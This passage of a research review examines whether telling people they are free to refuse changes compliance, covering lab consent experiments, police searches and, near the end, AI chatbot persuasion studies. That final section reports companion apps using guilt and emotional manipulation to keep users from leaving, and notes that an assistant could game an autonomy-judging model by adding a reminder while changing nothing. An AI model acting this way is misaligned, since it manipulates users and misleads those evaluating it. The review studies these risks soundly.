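American results are stronger evidence against the idea that pressure backfires. Albarracin, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Rather than inducing psychological reactance, requiring vaccination strengthens intentions to vaccinate*, asked people to imagine that their employer either required vaccination against a new disease or preferred it but told them that "vaccination is up to you". In a preregistered experiment with 606 adults, chosen to resemble the US population, average intention to be vaccinated was 3.59 out of 5 with the requirement and 3.36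 with the free choice, a difference of 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.42). People high in trait reactance responded to the requirement as everyone else did.

Someone who refuses an employer's requirement could lose their job, so the result is weak evidence about whether the word "must" in a leaflet persuades anyone. The requirement increased people's intention to get vaccinated but barely changed their beliefs about vaccination. They rated its benefits at 3.41 with the requirement and 3.39 without it, and the requirement had no significant effect on whether they thought vaccination was common, fair or a duty.

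Pressure to get one vaccine can also affect other health behavior, which a question about that vaccine alone would miss. In *Vaccination policy reactance*, Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues (2021) ran surveys and experiments with 4,629 people in Germany and the United States. They concluded that reactance to a COVID-19 vaccine mandate could make people less willing to get vaccinated against influenza and to follow other protective measures. An employer's mandate might therefore fill its vaccination appointments but make staff less cooperative about other precautions.

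### When people feel uncertain

People's reactions to a message may depend on their state of mind when they read it as well as their personality. In 2021 Benjamin Rosenberg and Jason Siegel studied how uncertainty affects reactions to controlling and supportive scenarios. They started from the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm's argument in *Escape from Freedom* that people can find freedom frightening and look for an authority to relieve them of it. Participants who felt safe and certain beforehand reacted most strongly to a controlling message. Those who felt uncertain showed no difference in reactance between the controlling and supportive versions.

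Rosenberg and Siegel's *Don't Tread on Me* interprets this as a sign that uncertainty makes a threat to freedom less unpleasant. If so, supportive wording is less useful with an anxious reader, who may be content to follow instructions. However, the result concerns how annoyed people felt, and people who are not annoyed are not necessarily persuaded. The uncertainty was also a general feeling of vulnerability. Someone who feels secure but is unsure whether a particular claim is true may still resent a writer who tells them what they must believe.

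### "It's your decision" in counselling

In motivational interviewing, a style of counselling widely used for drinking, smoking and other health problems, counsellors try to draw out a client's own reasons for changing instead of arguing for change. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* lists several things counsellors should do, including emphasising clients' control over their decisions and steering the conversation towards change. The counsellor is therefore not neutral about what the client decides.

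Researchers study these sessions by labelling each remark in a recording. They label the counsellor's remarks by type, such as a question, praise or a statement that the decision is the client's. They also mark when the client produces "change talk", meaning anything in favour of changing, such as a wish, a reason or a promise. They can then calculate how often change talk follows each type of remark. *Realist-informed review of motivational interviewing for adolescent health behaviors* describes one such analysis, in which Carcone and colleagues coded adolescents' sessions with highly trained counsellors. Statements emphasising the adolescent's autonomy were more likely to lead to change talk, and affirming statements were the least effective.

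This is better evidence than a comparison of whole sessions, because the coders know which remark came first. But it cannot establish that the remark caused the reply, because counsellors choose when to say what. For example, a counsellor might make 200 remarks, 40 of them about the client's freedom to decide. Whatever the counsellor says, the client might respond with change talk to 60 per cent of remarks when already thinking about quitting, and to 20 per cent when more defensive.

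If the counsellor makes 30 of the 40 statements about freedom at receptive moments, change talk will follow 20 of the 40, or 50 per cent. If 60 of the other 160 remarks come at receptive moments, change talk will follow 56 of the 160, or 35 per cent. The statements about freedom would look more effective than the other remarks even though they had no effect. The bias could also make them look less effective than they are, if counsellors mainly say "it's your decision" when a client is resisting change. Researchers could settle the matter by prompting counsellors at random points in a session to make either such a statement or a neutral one, and then comparing the replies.

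Even then, change talk would be an imperfect outcome. *Toward systematic integration between self-determination theory and motivational interviewing* notes that only change talk that expressed commitment predicted whether clients later stayed abstinent. Self-determination theory, a theory of motivation, distinguishes acting willingly from acting under pressure, but change talk can reflect either. A smoker who says "I need to stop" may want to stop, or may feel guilty and say what the counsellor seems to expect, and the remark counts as change talk in both cases. *Self-determination theory in health care and its relations to motivational interviewing* warns that counsellors who push for as much change talk as possible can end up controlling their clients. A counsellor could repeatedly tell clients that the decision is theirs while making it clear which decision would please the counsellor.

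## Do people told they may refuse feel free to refuse?

A client who hears "it's your decision" may know this is true and still find it hard to disappoint the counsellor. The assistants in the street experiments mostly recorded who agreed, not how free people felt to refuse, so the results cannot show whether passers-by had the same difficulty. Roseanna Sommers, a legal scholar, and Vanessa Bohns, who studies behaviour in organisations, measured both, using a request that most people say they would turn down.

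### Handing over an unlocked phone

*The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (Sommers and Bohns, 2019) reports experiments in which undergraduates at an American university came to a laboratory for a study. Before it began, an experimenter asked each participant to unlock their phone and hand it over so that the experimenter could take it outside "to check for some things". The experimenters were students too and wore ordinary clothes. If a participant asked what the check was for, the experimenter mentioned a list of illegal apps.

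Of 103 people asked for their phones, 100 handed them over, 56 of them without hesitating. Another 100 students, assigned at random, only read about the request, in the same laboratory and with the same experimenters. Of these, 28 per cent said they would comply, and 14 per cent thought a reasonable person would. They also expected to feel freer than the people who were actually asked, averaging 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.3. The scale combined five questions, including how easy and how awkward it was to say no.

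*Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (Sommers and Bohns, 2024) reports a similar gap in later experiments, in which 27 per cent predicted that they would allow the search and 92 per cent did. The gap also appeared when the experimenters asked to search bags instead of phones, when the sample was more representative, and when people could earn money for accurate predictions.

A second experiment in the 2019 paper is more important for the BYAF phrase. Half of the participants also heard "You have the right to refuse", along with an assurance that refusing would not affect their payment or their part in the study. Among the 105 people who faced the request, 83 per cent of those who heard this notice complied, compared with 90 per cent of those who did not hear it. Those who heard it felt slightly freer on average (d = 0.24). Neither difference was statistically significant.

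The experiment had only about 50 people in each group, too few to establish Sommers and Bohns's conclusion that the notice did little to change behaviour or make people feel freer. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the notice's effect on compliance runs from a fall of about 20 percentage points to a rise of about 5. The researchers would have needed roughly 330 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real fall from 90 to 83 per cent. The experiment does show that a notice of this kind doesn't make most people comfortable refusing, since more than four in five people who received it still gave up their phones.

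Sommers and Bohns asked everyone whether they could have refused and still received full payment. Of those who had heard or read the notice, 81 per cent were sure that they could, compared with only 30 per cent of those who had not. The notice corrected people's beliefs about the consequences of refusing, but most of those who received it complied anyway. Sommers and Bohns therefore argue that the reason for complying is "social, not informational". Refusing implies that the experimenter is untrustworthy or has asked for something improper, which is just as awkward for a person who knows their rights.

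The notice seemed to affect people differently when they only imagined the request. Their predicted compliance rose from 12 to 30 per cent, a difference just short of statistical significance. Sommers and Bohns suggest that a friendly mention of rights made the request look more acceptable. If so, studies in which people read a request may be a poor guide to how the same words work in person. That weakens one of the main pieces of evidence for the reactance account. Carpenter and Pascual found that the phrase lowered perceived threat, but they found this in an online survey, which people answered with nobody in front of them waiting for a reply.

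It is less certain that people who handed over their phones wanted to refuse. Perhaps the students who imagined the request were wrong about how they would react, and those who faced it minded little. Sommers and Bohns think this unlikely, partly because 17 people in the second experiment gave up their phones and then said a reasonable person would not have done so. But about four in five of those who complied did not say this. They may have been defending what they had just done, or trusted a university not to harm them. Sommers and Bohns accept that their design cannot settle which group showed its true preferences.

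### Giving people words to refuse with

If people comply because refusing is awkward, an asker could help by making it less awkward. Schlund, Sommers and Bohns tested this with the same phone request. Everyone learned that they could refuse without losing payment, but only one group also heard what to say. In the first study, the experimenter told that group, "If you'd like to refuse, please say the words, 'I'd rather not.'" The two student experimenters did not know what result to expect, a precaution that most of the street studies lacked.

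Schlund and colleagues then revised the scripts to make the difference starker. The experimenter now referred twice either to the right to refuse or to how to refuse, and offered "No, thank you" as a second wording. They piloted the new scripts with 38 people, then ran a larger study with the same materials.

| | People | Gave up phone, told of right | Gave up phone, given words | Felt freedom, told of right | Felt freedom, given words |
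|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 174 | 80% | 70% | 4.25 | 4.71 |
| Pilot | 38 | 95% | 58% | 3.88 | 4.89 |
| Study 2 | 323 | 83% | 78% | 4.51 | 4.83 |

In all three samples, people who were given words for refusing felt freer to refuse than people who were told only that they had the right. Schlund and colleagues pooled the two main studies and found a small effect (d = 0.27, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.45). If people from the two groups were paired at random, the person given the words would feel freer in about 58 pairs out of 100.

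The effect on compliance is less clear. In the pooled results, the odds of refusing were 1.54 times as high for people who received the words, with an interval from 0.99 to 2.37 and a p-value of .053. If 82 per cent of people comply when they hear only of their right, about 75 per cent would comply when they also have the words. The interval runs from no change to a fall of about 16 percentage points. Compliance may well fall modestly, but the studies were too small to establish this.

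The pilot found a much larger gap in compliance, 37 points, but with 19 people in each group, that was a difference of only seven people. Schlund and colleagues found that participants' age, gender and ethnicity did not explain why the gap shrank to 5 points in the larger study. The most likely explanation is chance, which can easily produce a large difference between groups this small. The researchers therefore left the pilot out of their main pooled analysis. The effect on compliance is statistically significant only if the pilot, the least reliable of the three samples, is included.

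Schlund and colleagues attribute the results to the fear of being rude, a social barrier that an assurance about payment does not remove. People learn roughly how to agree to a request as part of good manners, but few have a gracious refusal ready when put on the spot. An asker who gives them the words for refusing also shows that he or she will not be offended to hear them.

The experiments fit this account but do not fully test it. Neither study included a plain request, so they cannot show that telling people of their right does nothing. The earlier experiment compared telling people of their right with a plain request and found d = 0.24, which was not significant with 105 people. Study 2 found the same effect size for adding the words, which was significant with 323. Telling people of their right and adding the words may each make them feel slightly freer, with the second effect better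 established only because more people took part.

The questionnaire may also exaggerate the benefit a little. One of its three questions was how easy it was to say no, and a person who has just learned what to say might answer "easier" without feeling less uneasy about saying it.

Other researchers have found a similar effect with different requests. In the twelve experiments in *Please and no, thank you*, people went along with polite requests far more than they wanted to (d = 0.95). Giving them a more polite way to accept hardly mattered, but letting them say "No, thank you" instead of a bare "No" reduced compliance (d = −0.34). That is close to the effect of the supplied words on compliance with the phone request (about 0.24 on the same scale). A polite way to refuse therefore seems to help whether or not anyone has told people they may refuse.

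### Drivers who could decline a search

Police searches provide evidence from outside the laboratory, where refusing can matter much more. American police may search a car without a warrant or any suspicion if the driver consents voluntarily, and the federal constitution does not require them to say that the driver may refuse. In 1995 Ohio's highest court set a stricter rule, requiring officers to tell drivers stopped for traffic offences that they were "free to go" before beginning any voluntary questioning (Supreme Court of Ohio, 1997). The US Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1996.

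In the doctoral dissertation *Voluntary Consent or Obedience to Authority* (1999), Illya Lichtenberg used the change as a natural experiment, comparing the Ohio Highway Patrol's consent searches from 1987 to 1991 with those from 1995 to 1997. Between 90 and 95 per cent of drivers consented, and the warning did not change the rate. The law professor Janice Nadler notes in *No Need to Shout* (2002) that consent rose very slightly in Ohio after the warning was introduced, but also rose slightly in Maryland, where police gave no warning. This makes it less likely that a wider trend hid a benefit of the warning.

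Lichtenberg also interviewed 54 of the Ohio drivers, of whom 49 had consented. All but two of the 49 said they had been afraid of what would happen if they refused, including a long delay, damage to the car, arrest or even a beating. Forty-seven of the 49 thought the police would have searched the car even without their consent. The fear had some basis, because two of the five drivers who refused said officers searched them anyway, and a third said an officer threatened to retaliate later.

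These answers suggest that the drivers faced a different obstacle from the students in the laboratory. Most of the students believed they could refuse without penalty but complied anyway, whereas the drivers did not believe a refusal would count. Embarrassment may have influenced the drivers too, but a driver who expects a search in any case, and perhaps a night in jail, has a practical reason to agree. Giving drivers the words "I'd rather not" would not remove that reason.

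The Ohio result is weaker evidence about the BYAF phrase than it first appears. Sommers and Bohns point out that the warning told drivers they could leave, not that they could refuse the search. Most of the drivers who should have heard the warning did not remember it, and according to Lichtenberg, most of those who did said it often came with a threat. The interviews also covered only a small share of the drivers, because most of those Lichtenberg tried to reach could not be found or did not reply.

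New Jersey tried a more direct warning. From 1975 its courts required that drivers know of their right to refuse a consent search, and the state police began using written consent forms for every such search. When the state's supreme court reviewed the practice in 2002, 95 per cent of drivers who were asked still consented. The court decided that it could no longer trust this consent to be voluntary, and barred officers from asking without a reasonable suspicion. The rate without the forms is unknown, but it could have been at most five percentage points higher.

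Two cities in North Carolina appear to show the opposite. Fayetteville required written consent from March 2012. Epp and Erhardt (2020) found in *The use and effectiveness of investigative police stops* that consent searches fell from 4.2 to 0.22 a month per 10,000 residents. They note that drivers may have started refusing much more often, or that officers may have seen less point in asking.

The second explanation, that officers stopped asking, is much easier to believe. Suppose nine in ten drivers agreed before the reform. If officers had kept asking as often, fewer than one in twenty could have agreed afterwards. A form is unlikely to have caused such a large drop, since New Jersey's drivers kept signing theirs. People in Fayetteville had also been arguing about racial disparities in policing for months before the rule took effect, so officers had other reasons to be careful.

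Durham introduced a written consent form in October 2014, and consent searches fell from about 62 to 29 a month over the first six months. But Baumgartner, Epp and Shoub (2015) found in *Summary of Durham Stops and Searches Before and After Written Consent Policy* that searches based on probable cause, which require evidence but not permission, rose from 31 to about 80. Overall, drivers were no less likely to have their cars searched. Officers may have replaced one legal ground with another. Baumgartner and colleagues did not find this substitution in Fayetteville.

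The figures from both cities leave out how many drivers officers asked, so nobody can calculate the proportion who agreed. New York City now collects this number. The city's *Guidance regarding consent searches* requires police to publish the number of requests that people refused as well as the number of searches, starting with the quarter that began in July 2024. Officers must also explain that they will not carry out the search if the person says no, which addresses the Ohio drivers' main doubt more directly than "free to go" did. The figures will show how often people refuse, but without a comparison group they cannot show how many refuse because of the explanation.

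### A right to refuse and a usable way to refuse

A right to refuse is a promise about what the other party will do. It helps people who did not know they had a choice, if they believe it. A usable way to refuse is something a person can easily do at that moment, such as saying a polite sentence, ticking a box or putting a letter in the bin. People can have the right without a usable way to refuse, as seems to have been the case for most of the students with the phones.

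The Durham Police Department's *Consent to Search Form* records that the person has heard of their right to refuse, and it has a box marked "Check if consent denied". A driver who finds it hard to say no aloud can tick the box instead. But the officer is still at the window, and Sommers and Bohns expect a written form to make little difference if the person who wants the signature stands over whoever is filling it in.

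People refuse much more readily when they don't have to do it face to face. Nadler describes how police in Ridgewood, New Jersey, mailed 2,700 forms asking parents for advance permission to enter their homes if officers heard that teenagers were drinking there. Only 20 came back signed. Parents could refuse by ignoring the form, but some probably never read it, as Nadler acknowledges, so the figure exaggerates how many objected. In earlier experiments by Bohns and colleagues, strangers also complied less with requests made by flyer or email than with the same kind of request made in person.

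### Why a small favour might be different

In the larger cancer-donation study, giving was about 14 points higher with a sentence about freedom. In the phone experiment, agreement was 7 points lower with a similar sentence, though that difference could be chance. If both results are sound, one reason they differ could be how many people would have agreed without the sentence.

Telling people they may refuse may persuade some who would otherwise have refused in order to protect their freedom. It may also let others refuse who would otherwise have agreed out of embarrassment. Suppose, using invented figures, that the assurance persuades 15 per cent of those who would otherwise refuse, and lets 10 per cent of those who would otherwise agree refuse. Agreement would then rise if fewer than 60 per cent of people would have agreed without the assurance, and fall if more than 60 per cent would have.

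If 10 people in 100 would accept a plain request, telling everyone they may refuse gains 13 or 14 acceptances and loses one, so agreement rises to about 22 per cent. If 90 in 100 would accept, it gains one or two and loses nine, so agreement falls to about 82 per cent. The same share of refusers and the same share of accepters change their answer in both cases. The first case resembles requests on the street, where many people would refuse, and the second resembles requests in the laboratory, where many would agree reluctantly.

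Farley and colleagues' result is one exception. When their assistants added "feel free to say no" to a request to borrow a phone, nearly everyone agreed, so hardly anyone can have used the assurance to refuse. Asking to make a call on someone's phone is also less intrusive than asking to take it, unlocked, into another room, but that alone does not explain why the words worked so well.

The situations also differ in how much power the asker has. A student collecting for charity cannot stop a passer-by from walking on, so the statement that the passer-by may refuse is obviously true. A laboratory participant has come to do what the experimenter asks and must face that person afterwards. A stopped driver cannot leave until the officer allows it. As the asker's power grows, people have more reason to doubt the assurance, and a formal mention of rights may sound like a routine step before the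 search rather than an invitation to decline it. Nadler compares this to an officer's "May I see your license and registration please?", which drivers do not hear as a real question.

Wording could matter as well. "You are free to accept or refuse" mentions both choices in a friendly way, while "You have the right to refuse" is typical of legal notices and consent forms. Nobody has yet tested the same sentence with both a small favour and an intrusive demand, each made by an equal and by someone in authority, so the explanations based on starting rates and authority both remain guesses.

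### Telling relief from a new obligation

Even if the phrasing reliably increased agreement, that would not show whether people felt less pressed or more obliged. Researchers would need to know what people wanted to do as well as what they did. Asking people to predict their behaviour would not provide this, since the students who imagined the phone request predicted theirs so badly.

One way to test whether people feel free to refuse is to let some of them answer in private. Sommers and Bohns proposed letting people decline the phone request by ticking "no" on a form. For a charity collection, an assistant could give each person an envelope to seal and post in a box later, with or without money in it. The proportion who give is a rough measure of how many people want to give when nobody is watching.

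Suppose 25 in 100 people give in private and 15 in 100 give when a collector asks them directly. If adding "but you are free" to the direct request raises giving to 25 per cent, the phrase may only have removed an urge to resist the collector. If it raises giving to 40 per cent, many people are giving who would not have given in private, and the phrase has added some pressure or reward. This comparison with private giving is imperfect, because some people enjoy being seen to be generous and give more in public without feeling pressured.

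The researchers would also have to ask about freedom and obligation separately, because the guilt and commitment explanations predict that people can feel both freer to refuse and more obliged to agree. Someone who agreed to avoid feeling guilty might still report feeling quite free to say no on the three questions that Schlund and colleagues used, and the researchers could not tell from those answers that guilt was the reason. A fourth question, about how bad the person would have felt after refusing, would begin to separate the two feelings.

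## Experiments and audits with AI systems

No known experiment has had a chatbot, robot or language model add the BYAF phrase to a request for some people and leave it out for others. The nearest studies change several features of a message at once or compare whole persuasion strategies. A chatbot would be a convenient way to test the phrase because researchers could control the delivery as closely as with a printed request. Refusing a chatbot should also be less awkward than refusing a person, since nobody is standing there waiting for the answer.

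### A vaccination chatbot that left the choice to its users

*The Effects of Expressing Empathy/Autonomy Support Using a COVID-19 Vaccination Chatbot* (Trzebiński, Claessens and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest test. In spring 2021, the researchers asked 196 unvaccinated Belgian adults to spend a few minutes asking a chatbot about COVID-19 vaccines. The chatbot matched each question to a ready-made answer. For about half the participants, many of these answers included extra sentences meant to show empathy or support the user's autonomy. One of them, "The final choice to get vaccinated is entirely up to you", is very close to the "but you are free" phrase. The other participants got the same answers without the extra sentences.

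Only three of the 17 extra passages were about the user's right to choose. Most of the others praised people for asking ("Good question!") or sympathised with their worries, so the experiment mainly tested a friendlier chatbot. Participants saw a passage only if they asked a question whose answer contained it, so some may never have read that the decision was theirs.

The friendlier chatbot did not make people feel more autonomous. Its users scored an average of 2.94 out of 5 for perceived autonomy, compared with 3.05 for users of the plain version. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 0.34 points to a rise of about 0.12, so any benefit was probably small. But the questionnaire was a poor measure of freedom. Its ten statements included "I have great confidence in the chatbot", and none was about whether the user felt free to refuse the vaccine.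 On average, only 53 per cent of the chatbot's answers in a conversation were correct, and annoyance at the errors could have lowered the scores in both groups.

The extra sentences did seem to do harm when the chatbot kept replying that it did not understand. When about 13 per cent of the replies in a conversation were like this, users of the friendlier version scored roughly 0.4 points lower for autonomy than users of the plain one. Trzebiński and colleagues think that kind words raise users' expectations, so the failures disappoint them more. They found only marginal evidence that the effect carried over to users' intention to get vaccinated.

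Only 44 of the 196 people behind that finding saw any such reply, and they may have asked unusual questions. The finding is still a plausible warning about the BYAF phrase. Someone who is told the choice is theirs, but can't get the information they need to make it, has good reason to think the assurance means little. Current language models rarely reply that they don't understand, but they can give a confident wrong answer, which leaves the user with no sign that anything is missing.

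### Commands and suggestions from machines

Researchers were testing forceful language from machines well before ChatGPT. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) describes two earlier experiments with conflicting results. Roubroeks and colleagues found that advice about sustainability aroused more reactance when it came from a machine that seemed more like a social being, particularly if the wording was controlling. Ghazali and colleagues found that commanding dietary advice aroused more reactance as text on a screen than from a robot that also used non-verbal cues. The subject of the advice or the robot's manner might explain the difference. It is not yet known whether a more humanlike chatbot would arouse more or less reactance for "but you are free" phrasing to relieve.

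In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, researchers concluded that a robot giving orders as an authority figure could pressure people to continue a very tedious task. However, Hopkin's *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick* reports on a study in which robots were more persuasive when researchers presented them as peers than as authority figures.

Cox and colleagues ran an experiment with 158 American adults and a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants imagined that they had decided to follow sensible advice, such as eating less salt and fat, but now felt like having a large fast-food meal. They told the chatbot what they intended to do, and it tried to correct them in one of three styles. In the direct style, it used commands ("You should not…"). In the polite style, it made a suggestion, sometimes beginning "I respect your choice, but have you considered…". In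 the third style, it seemed to let a blunt opinion slip out and then corrected itself. Participants rated each message on scales from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | Direct | Polite | Slip and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |

The polite style scored lowest on threat and anger and highest on persuasiveness. Anger differed by 0.70 standard deviations between the direct and polite styles. In the pooled message experiments, the average correlation between forceful wording and anger was 0.21, equivalent to a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations. The study had no human adviser for comparison, but commands from a machine evidently can still anger people.

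This is weak evidence about the effect of the words "I respect your choice". The language model wrote a new message each time, and some of the polite messages did not mention choice. Some polite messages also gave a reason, such as that a meal with vegetables "could be a healthier option for you", while the direct messages that Cox and colleagues print give none. The direct style was also blunter than most advice from a commercial chatbot. A better test would add "I respect your choice" to half of a set of otherwise identical suggestions.

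The position of those words matters too. The BYAF phrase comes last and leaves the listener free to refuse, whereas "I respect your choice, but…" comes before the recommendation, so a reader may take it as the usual preface to a disagreement.

People's ratings of a message's persuasiveness may also be poor predictors of what they will do. In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided about a donation after discussing it with an AI chatbot or another person, or after receiving no advice. They judged the AI advisers more convincing, rational and trustworthy than the human ones, but also more sycophantic. The chatbots offered more facts and justified their recommendations more often. Yet donation decisions did not differ between the three groups.

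### Facts and techniques in large persuasion trials

Two sets of much larger trials measured how much language models could change people's opinions and actions, and how much the technique mattered. None of the techniques involved telling people they were free to disagree or refuse, but the results give an idea of how much adding such a sentence could increase persuasion.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. When the only instruction was "Be as persuasive as you can", the conversations moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a control group. An instruction to use facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points. The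 next best strategy beat the basic instruction by 1.4 points, and some strategies were less persuasive than the basic instruction.

Deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the other person's views and experiences and listens without judging, was one of the strategies that did worse. It is probably the closest of the strategies to autonomy support. It may have done worse because a model that spends its turns asking questions has less room for argument, so the result doesn't show that respectful wording puts people off. Across the strategies, conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive. A nine-word assurance takes up almost no room, so a model could add it without leaving out any facts.

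However, the claims were often inaccurate. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent otherwise. Telling users that the decision is theirs does not solve this problem, because they would still be basing it on false claims.

Most research on the phrase is about compliance, so experiments on what people do are relevant here as well as experiments on opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people did what a model asked. Its two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. In the persuasion group, a model talked with each participant for about seven minutes and tried to get them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. The control group talked with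 a model about something neutral. Persuasion raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

All eight strategies in the second experiment increased signing. The most effective, a combination of the other seven, raised it by 23.7 points. Building up people's commitment in stages raised it by 20.6 points, about the same as helping them plan when and how to act (21.2), so commitment had no special advantage here. The strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Facts about the issue were among the best ways to change opinions in both experiments, but they raised signing the least, by 16.2 points.

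The choice of technique therefore changed the result by at most 7.5 points, while having a persuasive conversation at all changed it by at least 16. If the BYAF phrase had an effect of similar size to these techniques, it would add a few points at best to what a model could already achieve. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause. These are also the people the phrase should persuade if it works by reducing reactance.

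Participants in this study could easily refuse. They decided after the conversation had ended, and to sign they had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. They could give up at any point without telling anyone, so embarrassment in front of an asker can hardly explain the 20-point rise, although some participants may have wanted to please the researchers who were paying them.

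It is unknown how pressured people felt. After the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants about the seven mechanisms that the strategies were meant to trigger, including emotion, anticipated regret and commitment. None of the seven was pressure or the freedom to refuse, and the main results of the 2025 trials don't cover these either. Two strategies that produced the same number of signatures could have left the people who signed feeling very different amounts of pressure.

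A trial of this kind could settle whether the phrase works on a screen. The second petition experiment had 9,950 responses. If the researchers had added the phrase for a random half, each group would have had nearly 5,000 responses. That is about twice the number needed to detect a rise in agreement from 20 to 23 per cent, the effect that the low-risk street studies suggest. Software should add the sentence after the model has written its message, because a model told to mention freedom might also change the rest of what it writes. A third group would need a neutral sentence of the same length.

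### What assistants and companions do in ordinary use

Experiments show what a chatbot can do when researchers give it instructions, but its behavior without them has to be observed in audits of real products. In some companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner, audits have found nearly the opposite of the "but you are free" (BYAF) technique.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. According to a summary in msg global's *manipulative tactics of ai chatbots*, they sent more than 1,000 farewells and classed about 40 per cent of the replies as manipulative. Some replies suggested the user was leaving too soon ("Leaving already?") or offered a reward for staying, such as a selfie. Others claimed the companion would suffer ("I exist only for you…"), demanded an explanation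 or ignored the goodbye. In the most extreme replies, the companion described physically holding the user back: "I grabbed your wrist to stop you from leaving."

Nobody disputes that users are free to say goodbye, but these replies make it feel unkind to do so. The students faced much the same obstacle when an experimenter asked for their phones. Saying "You're free to go whenever you like" would at least not add to it. But an app could follow that sentence with a plea to stay, so an auditor would have to judge the whole reply.

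General assistants also use persuasion without being asked to. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) examined everyday replies from several language models and found that they relied mostly on logic and evidence, but used more emotional appeals when the subject was mental health. Users often invite this influence. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) analysed 68,000 prompts from public collections and found that between 2023 and 2026 people increasingly treated language models as all-knowing authorities on subjective personal questions. Many people did not realise how often they did this and were unhappy about it when they saw an analysis of their own use.

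In the largest audit, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier on 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, where some of them worked. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of these harms.

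Many of these users asked the assistant to decide for them what to say to a partner or whether they had been in the wrong, and they often accepted its answer as given. A few came back to say that they had sent a message the assistant had written and immediately regretted it. One typical remark was "I should have listened to my own intuition." In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with at least moderate potential for harm received a higher share of positive ratings than average.

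Sharma and colleagues did not count how often Claude told people that a decision was theirs, and no such count is known for any other assistant. In one experiment, however, they used a second model to judge whether an assistant's replies supported or undermined users' control over their own decisions. They found cases where two replies gave identical advice but got different verdicts only because one added something like "but you know best".

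Those verdicts are defensible, since a reminder could prompt someone to think again. But the advice was the same, and nobody had checked whether the reminder changed what users did with it. If developers trained an assistant to score well with a judge like this one, the assistant could learn to add the reminder and change nothing else. Its score for respecting autonomy would then improve even if its users had no more control.

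Counting how often an assistant says "it's up to you" would have the same weakness, because the sentence can follow either a fair account of two options, where it is accurate and perhaps unnecessary, or a one-sided case for one of them. A useful audit would record which came first and whether users then questioned the advice, asked about alternatives or just accepted it. It would also need to randomize whether the assistant uses the phrase, because an assistant may otherwise say it mainly to users who are already hesitating.

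### Would the phrase work the same way from a machine?

Nobody has compared the effect of "but you are free" when a person says it with its effect when an AI system does, so whether it works as well from an AI system can only be inferred from related evidence. The answer also depends on why the phrase works when people use it, which remains unsettled. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found too little evidence to say whether language models or humans are more persuasive overall. That result gives no reason to expect every persuasion technique to be weaker when an AI system uses it, though particular techniques could be.

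Explanations based on manners seem the least likely to carry over to chatbots. Most users wouldn't worry about hurting a chatbot's feelings, so the fear of seeming rude should matter less. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which people doing a tedious computer task protested significantly more to a robot experimenter than to a human one. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people who had spent a week asking chatbots for advice were more comfortable seeking it from a chatbot than from friends, acquaintances or experts. Both findings suggest less fear of being judged, although being comfortable asking for advice is not the same as being comfortable saying no. Users who form attachments to companion apps may well be an exception.

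Reciprocity should weaken for a similar reason, because a chatbot gives up nothing by offering a way out and its users have no concession to return. People may even distrust generous offers from a machine. In *Too good to be true* (2024), a person or a small robot offered cookies to people on a university campus, sometimes with two dollars for eating one. The researchers concluded that people reject free gifts from robots because they infer bad intentions. Telling users, unprompted, that they are free to refuse could arouse the same suspicion, particularly in a sales chat.

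Reactance has a better chance of carrying over from human askers to AI ones. A command can threaten a freedom whoever issues it, as the angrier reactions to Cox and colleagues' blunt chatbot suggest. Participants may have been reacting to the chatbot itself or to the company or official body they imagined behind it, but this makes little difference to the theory. Commitment might carry over too, because it depends on how people see their own decision rather than how they see the asker.

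These differences could make the phrase either more or less effective. In the invented case from the phone experiments, the phrase persuades 15 per cent of those who would otherwise refuse, but leads 10 per cent of those who would otherwise agree to refuse. If half of people accept the plain request, the phrase raises agreement from 50 to 52.5 per cent. Suppose instead that a machine asks, and that only 2 per cent of those who would agree do so out of embarrassment and refuse once they hear the phrase. If reactance is as strong as before, agreement rises to 56.5 per cent. If reactance is much weaker, so that the phrase persuades only 3 per cent of refusers, agreement rises only to 50.5 per cent.

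The last case fits better with the finding that the phrase works less well when the request is not made face to face. The phrase also has less pressure to relieve in most chatbot conversations, because users have usually started the conversation and can close the window, whereas a stranger in the street interrupts people. But a customer who needs something the chatbot controls, such as a refund, is a little like the driver at the roadside, and may doubt that they can refuse an offer without consequences.

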